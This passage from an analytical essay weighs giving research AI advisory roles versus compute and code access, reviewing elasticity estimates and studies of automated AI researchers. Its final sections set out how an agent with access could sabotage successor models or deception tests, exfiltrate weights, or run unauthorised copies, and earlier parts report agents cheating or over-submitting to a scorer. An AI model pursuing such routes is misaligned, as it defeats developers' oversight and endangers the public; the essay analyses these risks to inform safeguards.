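| Advisory role, each experiment worth twice as much | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
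| Access, each experiment worth twice as much | 3.75 | 7.7 | 11.9 |

A company that keeps its AI in an advisory role works at 86% of the pace it would reach by giving the AI access to compute and training code if the elasticity is 0.5, and at 25% if it is 2. Making each experiment more valuable can widen this gap. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the value of each experiment lowers the company's relative pace from 86% to 76%, because chips are then less scarce and the missing labour matters more.

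The equal weights of 0.5 are also an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right weight for each input is its share of the company's research spending, if the company minimises its costs. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one-third on labour, thirty times the labour multiplies output by 1.5, 3.1 and 6.2 at the three elasticities, which weakens the case for access at each one.

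Agents also run on chips that could be running experiments. Cunningham and his co-authors quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose the company in the example gives up a tenth of its experiment compute to double its agents, from 30 to 60 times the original labour. Research would slow from 1.9 to 1.8 times its original speed at an elasticity of 0.5, but speed up from 5.5 to 7.3 times at an elasticity of 1.

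### An estimate from what companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The stronger this response to prices, the higher the elasticity. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour easy substitutes.

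Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. As leading models grow, informative experiments may have to grow with them, so research may depend on how many near-full-size experiments a company can run rather than how many chips it has. They calculated this number by dividing each company's research compute by its training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a shrinking share of their money on staff, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

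With 30 times the labour, output rises about 12-fold if the elasticity is 2.58 and does not rise if it is zero. The same 27 observations therefore support both sides of the dispute over access, depending on what counts as an experiment.

The higher figure is doubtful because adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, and it should have made no difference if chips were the right thing to count. But the lower figure has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for each company and year, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of near-full-size experiments in every year. The lower figure therefore means little as an estimate of how companies trade experiments against staff, and they say it could be "badly wrong".

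The higher estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices in another way. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 makes compute and labour weak complements. The practical difference between 0.89 and 1 is small at this scale. Thirty times the labour gives 4.6 times the output at 0.89 and 5.5 times at 1.

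Whitfill and Wu's formula also includes a term for how much a company can learn from experiments smaller than full size. If researchers can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold this term constant, in effect assuming that AI is no better than people at judging from small runs. An AI adviser that was better at this would raise the term, which would have the same effect as giving the company more chips.

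A high elasticity of substitution between labour and compute doesn't necessarily favour giving AI access to compute and training code, as is usually assumed, because labour can replace compute in more than one way. Someone can write code so quickly that the company runs many tests that each use little compute, or think hard enough about a problem to make most of the tests unnecessary. The economists' data can't separate the two, since in both cases the company uses fewer chips per idea. If the elasticity is high because of careful thought, an adviser could supply most of what replaces the chips, and the company could keep its AI in an advisory role and lose little.

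### Where the research chips go

More recent figures on compute cast further doubt on the one-third assumption. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed it was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion. It combined the two into $5 billion of research and development compute because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. Epoch then worked out the cost of renting the chips for the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

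Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that those final runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the total. They found that final runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

On these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other research computing as on final runs, rather than a third as much. If the ratio had been nine at every company in every year, Whitfill and Wu's estimates would be unchanged, because a constant error doesn't affect their results. But the ratio changes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and projected that the company's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9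 billion in 2025.

The remaining nine-tenths also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases, which don't count as experiments here. Still, experiments clearly take a large share of the chips, so getting twice as much from each experiment would save a company far more compute than making its main runs more efficient.

Denain and Wu add that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips wait between runs, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. A company can therefore be short of compute and still waste some of it for lack of labour. An agent with access could fill those gaps overnight and repair the failed jobs, an advantage the formula leaves out. But an ordinary scheduling program could fill many of the gaps with experiments a person had already approved.

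### Reasons to expect a weaker limit

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains why he doubts that compute will hold research back for long. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI programs on fixed hardware. Sceptics at Epoch had cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were like manufacturing, the formula would cap its speed at about six times today's, however many AI researchers the company added.

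Davidson expects computing power to limit AI research less than studies of other industries suggest. Those studies usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, and he thinks it is reckless to apply their results to a change of several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, rather than smarter or faster ones. And when companies have time to reorganise around plentiful labour, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital tends to be closer to 1.

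He also finds it implausible that the maximum speed of AI research is below ten times the current pace, and doubts that it is below thirty times, because abundant labour could shrink experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and tune every part of the software. Most of his case depends on this judgement, which he formed partly in conversations with AI researchers. He concludes that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

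In the example above, Davidson's range means that thirty times the labour gives 4.1 to 5.5 times the output, and five times the labour gives 2.1 to 2.2 times. A company that kept its AI in an advisory role would therefore work at 41% to 51% of the pace it could reach with access. Even if he is right that compute matters less than the sceptics think, his estimate is far from 2.58, the value at which access would be worth most.

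Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that better algorithms offer a way round the limit. They estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every six months, so the same chips can run more experiments at that standard as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu's answer is that the company also uses the better algorithms in its main training run. If an experiment is useful only when it is close to the leading model in size, the company can't run any more of them than before.

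Davidson replies that researchers may not need experiments near full size, and that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen for a decade without progress slowing down. Growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected support the second point. The compute in leading training runs has grown four to five times a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times, so the number of full-size runs the stock could support has fallen by roughly a fifth to a third each year. But the leading companies may have taken a growing share of the chips, in which case the number they could run may have fallen more slowly. The trend is also weaker evidence than Davidson suggests, because total compute grew rapidly throughout, so nobody has seen progress continue with compute held fixed.

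Training compute could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Gundlach's team that better algorithms have improved pre-training by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. In the extreme case, an improvement would be useless until the company had a training run big enough to use it, however many excellent experiments it ran. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because those were the runs companies were building.

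Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% even with compute bottlenecks. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden later estimated about a 60% chance of a smaller event, in which software progress alone produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one.

### How much each better model adds

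Later work has not settled the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model.

Cunningham and his co-authors ask instead whether each improvement in AI already produces a larger one. They multiply three quantities, and progress would accelerate on its own if the product were greater than 1. The first is how much algorithmic progress a company gets from a given growth in research effort. They estimate this at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rises as algorithms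 improve. They estimate this at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. The third is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. The product exceeds 1 only if research effort rises by more than 15% per point.

To see how close companies are, the economists used Anthropic's poll, in which staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' speed. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The poll probably overstates the gain, so the true figure is likely to be lower, though the economists expect it to be rising.

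Their model also links the threshold to spending. If research effort depends on how good the agents are and how many of them run, the gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes to running agents, multiplied by a number that older studies put at between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running agents. No company publishes this share, and the economists assume it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. The model does not distinguish agents that give advice from agents that act, because it counts both as research effort.

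Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company properly measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute by giving its teams random amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change to distinguish between the possible elasticities. With equal weights, twice the labour gives 1.33 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 times at 1 and 1.46 times at 2, and managers can't estimate that finely. Ten times the labour would give 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times the output. The survey should therefore ask about a tenfold change, although few managers have seen one.

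### What researchers expected in 2024

Two sets of interviews from 2024 show what AI researchers thought limited AI research before agents did much of the work. In March, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each of their colleagues had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the employees' answers.

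This is a 900-fold increase in labour, and the researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up.

With equal weights on compute and labour, a 900-fold increase in labour produces a twofold speed-up if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and a 20-fold speed-up if it is about 0.93. Every answer in the range therefore implies that compute and labour are complements, and the most optimistic answers are close to Davidson's later guess. These elasticities are rough, since a weight of one-third on labour would put the top answer's elasticity slightly above 1. The researchers also weren't thinking of a formula, and they counted gains from better experiments as part of the speed-up.

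The researchers disagreed about how large those gains would be, which is the more important question for the advisory role. Some expected little from better experiment design. One of them argued that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve on their choices. Another thought that a few experiments supply most of the value, so a system that picked more of those could make a big difference. If the first researcher is right, an adviser can't double the value of an experiment, and the lower rows of the table are out of reach.

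Some of the other gains on the list would need more than advice. A company can catch a design error by reading the plan, but it can save compute by ending a failing run early only if someone is monitoring the run and can stop it.

In August 2024, Epoch published a second set of interviews, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). The eight AI researchers and engineers interviewed expected AI to take over coding and debugging well before it could form hypotheses or interpret results. Two of them predicted that within five years agents would write code and experiments from a researcher's description, which agents at leading companies now do. By contrast, one researcher called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound.

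Owen left open whether compute would stop these savings from speeding up whole projects, though his interviewees pointed out that agents running their own experiments might need a lot of compute. Both studies now mainly record what insiders believed when the best tools wrote short pieces of code. The coding speeds they predicted are out of date, but the length of a training run does not depend on who wrote its code.

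### Experiments per researcher in 2026

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which has counted experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. The number rose during 2026, along with use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and reached its highest level in August. If researchers had been short of chips rather than time, better agents could have increased the number of experiments only by making each one smaller.

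However, OpenAI says it also had more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total includes compute for serving users, so it doesn't show how much the researchers received. A fairer test would compare the rise in experiments per person with the rise in compute per person. Only the part of the rise in experiments that extra compute can't explain would be evidence that labour had been the limit. Even this comparison would need care, because a ten-minute test and a week-long run each count as one experiment.

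OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In the formula, compute also becomes more of a bottleneck as labour grows, provided the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that already has 30 times the labour gains less than 2% by doubling it again, while doubling its compute nearly doubles its output. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model, and training of other models took up most of the freed chips within a week. Researchers evidently had other work ready to run, which suggests that chips were already scarce, although the replacement runs may have been less valuable.

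A single elasticity may also not fit all AI research, because the balance between compute and labour differs from one kind of research to another. One researcher interviewed in 2024 said that fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a little extra training, is limited by talent and uses a small fraction of compute. Writing better prompts, or better software around a finished model, needs even less compute and is limited by labour. The tests are short, so having a person start each one causes the greatest delay. Tests of new designs for pre-training need many more chips, and choosing the right test matters more than launching it quickly.

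But improvements in the kinds of research that need little compute could run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% of the chip's capacity, perfect engineering can only double its speed. Amdahl's law also applies here, because once agents have finished the easy improvements, further progress depends on the remaining research, where experiments are large and agents' speed helps least.

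The middle position, in which agents run the small experiments and people start the large ones, therefore suits work on kernels, prompts and the software around the model. It is less clearly suited to fine-tuning, because even a small run may produce a model that the company goes on to use.

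## Whether current systems contribute more by judging or by doing

In the formula for compute and labour, good advice works like extra chips because it helps the company learn more from each experiment. If a company limited its AI to giving advice, the share of the AI's benefit it kept would therefore depend on how valuable that advice is compared with everything else the AI contributes.

In AI research, judging means choosing a problem, picking the next experiment, and deciding which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. An AI system limited to advice can help with all of these. Doing means writing code, running experiments and repairing what breaks, and most of it needs access to compute and training code. A company that limits current systems to advice therefore keeps most of their value only if they are mainly good at judging.

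Most published tests mix judging and doing. Even in a test of engineering, an agent uses judgement when it reads one result and picks the next experiment.

### Problems that come with a score

Agents do best when they can measure their own progress. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

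Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speed-up on this test does not mean real training would become 52 times as fast. A researcher given a week would probably get well past a 4-fold speed-up. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models are given the same test, and a rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in eleven months is large even with these caveats. The task needs little judgement about goals because Anthropic sets the goal and the measure in advance.

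The project on weak supervisors is closer to research. It imitates a problem that people may face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student. The teacher labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the student learns from the labels. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

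(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct labels scored 80%, a student that reached 70% would have recovered half of the gap.

The task was to predict which of two chat replies is better. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97%, compared with 23% for two researchers. The researchers' figure was their best result from tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent their own. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which in effect let them practise on the test, so 97% is probably too high.

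The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they adapted it badly. They also think the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

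According to the project's development notes, the team asked Claude to write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance and then had agents work through them. These agents did much worse than agents that formed their ideas while experimenting. Many of the prepared ideas sounded principled but did not work, and the agents kept using compute on them when they would otherwise have changed direction after the first bad results. Wen and colleagues did not confirm this at full scale. If it holds, an AI adviser that delivers one long plan and then waits for the final results is a poor use of AI. An adviser that sees each result before advising again would avoid the problem but add a wait to every round.

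### Ten alignment failures

The largest test of this kind covers ten alignment failures, cases where a model acts against its developers' intentions, such as by deceiving users or obeying a disguised harmful request. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score based on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

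For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitor flagged cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, and the team excluded those.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, getting ahead after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150 tested attempts, some of which will have been lucky, while the researchers had only a handful of untested ideas. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of running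 experiments than for the quality of anyone's ideas.

The team also gave 30 new runs a human-written idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. In the weak-supervisor project, by contrast, agents did much better when each started from a different, deliberately vague direction, because agents without assigned directions drifted towards the same few ideas. The newer agents were more capable and shared a survey of the literature, and either could explain the difference. Wen and colleagues suggest that an automated project may need variety more than research taste. That is plausible when a trial takes half an hour on one chip, since agents can test all their ideas, but much less plausible when a trial takes a week on a thousand chips.

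In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and was allowed to do so only by writing training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't extend to alignment in general. Because training examples are text, an adviser could have supplied the same 2,400, but it would have had to wait more than 50 times for somebody to train the model and report the score.

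### Research without a score

In each of these projects, people had chosen the goal and built the measure before the agents started. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent and asked the original researchers to review the paper it wrote. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the question.

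One question was whether researchers can measure and adjust a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The team had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

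The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. The agent working on personality traits planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no alarm using the model's internal workings would do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, compared this to a "proof by example". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

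The agents could send each draft to a second AI system that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. A researcher who had read the same reviews might have done so. The criticism would have been more useful to a person than it was to the agents, and an AI that only gave advice could have provided all of it. Both papers were bad, however, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. It also listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and a person would have had to sort them.

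The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents were weakest between the first idea and the final criticism, when an approach had failed and they had to find another.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they list this among their possible biases. When the second question was rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all of the same failures occurred. That agent used up its model budget in just over two days, but it found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial ones. Both models have since been overtaken. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much progress at leading companies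 depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score.

### Judging the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately from execution. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

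Testing the model only at moments when the researcher picked a poor step favours the model. Suppose the two are equally good, and each independently picks a poor step three times in ten. At the moments when the researcher picked a poor step, the model will pick a good one seven times in ten, so it will look much better than the researcher. In practice the same moments are probably hard for both, which would shrink the advantage. Even so, a score of 64% doesn't show that the model's judgement is as good as the researcher's.

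Anthropic makes no such claim, and it also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's step had been strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results can be combined. If *q* is the share of a researcher's steps that are detours, the model wins in

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of all cases, which exceeds one half only if *q* is above 0.68. Few people would keep a researcher who went off course two times out of three. If one step in five is a detour, the model wins about 29% of the time. This is a rough calculation, since the judge was itself a Claude model and the 20% is not specific to Mythos Preview.

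In that example, an agent that always followed its own judgement would take the worse step 71% of the time. A researcher who saw both suggestions and could always tell which was better would improve 29% of her steps. So a model with worse judgement than hers can still be a very useful adviser. She would gain less in practice, because she has to choose without knowing how the session will end.

### Research taste as a number

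Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures only one part of research taste, since someone else has already chosen the problem. Its measure of a model's skill is a multiplier, equal to the compute the best human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs. Across eight tasks, the multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, and since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months. The models' final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, so the recent change is mainly that models reach a given result with less compute.

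Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have quick, reliable scores, which real projects often lack. They also wrote versions of four tasks that hid how the scoring worked. On these versions, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although a drop of that size could be chance with so few tasks. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. The strongest human participants used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

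None of 540 submissions from the models contained a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the human submissions did either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

Models are less reliable when they have to choose among their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments in sets of five and rank each set by how much the experiments were worth pursuing. Separate AI agents then tried to run all 415. Three AI auditors and two AI novelty checkers judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. A model's top choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. No person graded the experiments, and two of the three auditors were also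 among the six models under test, so Kanke can't show whether human researchers would rank the experiments better.

This seems to conflict with the test by Bansal and colleagues, in which the best model ranked ideas fairly well. But those models ranked changes to a working program with a known score, which is easier than judging which research question is worth asking. If models propose good experiments but can't pick out the best, a company should run all the ones that need little compute, which takes either an agent with access to compute and training code or a great deal of a person's time. It can't run all the ones that need a lot of compute, so a person still has to choose among them.

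The broadest choice is what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities in four fields. The proposals fall well short of the communities' taste. Models often find the directions that researchers work on but are worse at turning them into the specific approaches that researchers go on to pursue. However, the comparison measures how closely models match researchers' choices, not whether those choices are right, so a model with better taste than the whole field would also score badly.

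Other researchers measure taste by how quickly papers gain citations. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) measures it by the choice between two plausible next directions in the same project. Its results suggest that a model may behave differently when it predicts what the authors preferred than when it chooses a next step itself, so a score may depend on how the question is framed. Taste is now fairly measurable for choosing experiments that aim at a known score, but much less so for choosing the problem.

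### What researchers hand over

High-level planning makes up very little of what OpenAI's coding agents write, but OpenAI measured this in tokens, which are small units of text, and plans are short. If an agent writes a 1,000-token plan and then 200,000 tokens of code, planning is about 0.5% of its output, yet a bad plan would waste the rest. Researchers may also discuss their priorities in a chat window, and a count of coding agents' output could miss those discussions. The small share fits the view that people do the planning, but it doesn't show that agents plan badly.

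OpenAI's staff do seem to value AI systems' advice on troubleshooting. Researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for such problems have noticed fewer visitors, and one has stopped holding them. An AI system with read-only access could do much of this work, because it can open the logs, find the error and explain the fix.

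OpenAI also grouped its agents' tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. People still intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but that rate counts correcting a bad decision the same as supplying a missing file name. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have needed more help.

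Leading companies appear to leave the largest decisions to people. According to Kanke, METR assessed the agents inside four of these companies in early 2026 and found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### What an advisory role would keep

On this evidence, current systems contribute more by doing than by judging. They work best when they can try something, see a score and try again, and an advisory role interrupts that cycle. People would also ask an adviser for the work these systems do less well, such as choosing problems and recovering from a failed approach.

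The study of ten alignment failures allows a rough estimate of the loss. For each failure, five agents produced about 150 scored methods in up to 48 hours, or one method per agent every 1.6 hours. Suppose that a researcher works eight hours a day and spends fifteen minutes reading each proposal and starting the training run, as in the timing model. The five agents together then complete about 22 methods a day, so 150 methods take about seven days instead of two, and the researcher spends more than five hours of each day reading proposals and starting runs.

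However, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, or about 20 methods. If a researcher had to start every run, reaching that point would take about one working day. Limiting the agents to an advisory role would therefore keep the early gains but delay the later ones. Each of these runs used one chip for half an hour, so even a small compute budget at the experimenter level would remove the delay.

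Research without a score would lose less if agents were limited to an advisory role. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had all the access they needed and still wrote papers that the reviewers rejected. Stopping for a person can save time if the agent was about to spend days on a bad idea, and OpenAI's intervention rate suggests that people have to stop many of the longer tasks anyway. The advisory role would still slow the engineering between those stops, and engineering is what the agents did well.

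Better judgement would make an agent more valuable as an adviser, but limiting it to that role would also lose more relative to full access. The share of time spent waiting for the researcher would stay the same, while her interventions would help less. She adds something each time she steps in as long as her choices are usually better than the agent's, but once the agent's are usually better, she mostly adds delay, as happened to grandmasters in advanced chess.

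A model acting as an adviser could use some of its waiting time to think. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It used compute about 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, so the gain may not be real. If it is, a model that has to wait overnight for a researcher could spend the night improving its next proposal.

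Much depends on whether the three-month doubling on TasteVal carries over to research without a clear score. The little evidence there is suggests it might. On the four tasks with hidden scoring, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.057, and Opus 5.0, released less than a year later, had 0.54. Both multipliers were below the models' usual ones by a similar proportion, so progress on these tasks was no slower, at least between these two models. No comparable trend exists for choosing the problem, which is a different skill.

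A company could measure how good its agents' judgment has become by recording each time a researcher overrules one, then running both choices for a random sample of those cases. If the researchers' choices no longer gave better results, the only remaining reason to make agents wait for a person's approval would be the harm they could do without it.

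## What harm the access makes possible

A research agent at an AI company can affect its own successors, the tests that judge them, and the computers that could run copies of it. A coding agent that goes wrong at a bank can corrupt accounts or leak customers' data, which could be a disaster for the bank. But the bank has backups, and another company, whose systems the agent has never touched, builds the agent's next version.

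For the team that wants more worked solutions in its training data, the agent that writes them chooses part of what the next model learns. If the same agent also maintains the company's tests for deception, it can make a faulty model look sound. A test that finds 80 of every 100 faults instead of 90 still looks good, yet it misses twice as many. Access to computers matters because anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run many copies. If the agent could load the weights of the company's best model, and 16 chips could run a hundred copies at once, the team's budget of 2,000 chip-hours would keep those copies running for about five days.

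AI companies also tend to run internal systems with fewer safeguards than their products. Kwon and Casper note that researchers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that employees may be able to rewrite an internal system's standing instructions, so a careless or malicious employee could redirect it. Outsiders see little of this. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, but a model that only employees use doesn't get customer complaints or reviews. Such a model is usually the company's most capable. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

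### Three outcomes and the access they require

Delaney and colleagues group the harm into sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse, and theft or escape of model weights. Either an AI system acting on its own or an employee misusing one could be responsible. They consider means, motive and opportunity, of which access levels control only opportunity. The framework leaves out honest mistakes, such as bad code from a model that attempts a task too hard for it.

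Sabotage could mean poisoning the data that agents generate for the next model, or corrupting its training code or the AI systems that grade it. The effects could compound, since a damaged model may help build the one after it. Catastrophic misuse means people inside the company using a model for purposes such as developing biological weapons or launching large cyberattacks. If the weights leave the company, whoever has them can remove the safety training, and the developer can no longer monitor the model or shut it down.

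The table gives the lowest level at which an AI system could do each of these things with permissions the company had given it.

| Outcome | First level at which the AI could do it itself | What an adviser or reader could still do through a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a single project | Experimenter: spoils or misreports its own trials | Recommend poor experiments or misinterpret results |
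| Sabotage of the next model | Contributor: changes the training code, the data or the tests | Hand over a change with a hidden fault for a person to merge |
| Sabotage of a main training run in progress | Operator: alters the run | Recommend a harmful setting |
| Misuse to develop weapons | Adviser: answers are enough | The same |
| Misuse for a cyberattack | Experimenter, if its workspace has a route to the internet | Write the attack for an insider to launch |
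| Theft or escape of the weights | Experimenter, if its experiments load the weights and it has a route out | Help an insider get past the company's security |
| Unauthorised copies running inside the company | Experimenter within its budget; operator on a large scale | Persuade a person to start them |

The middle position, in which agents run experiments but people control the shared code and the main run, guards against the harms in the second and third rows of the table. It does little to prevent theft or cyberattacks, which require a workspace with a connection to the outside rather than permission to change the main run. The compute budget doesn't help much either, because copying a file uses hardly any compute. Even an agent that can only read may have a way to send something out if it can open the weight files and look things up on the internet.

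### When a mistake can no longer be corrected

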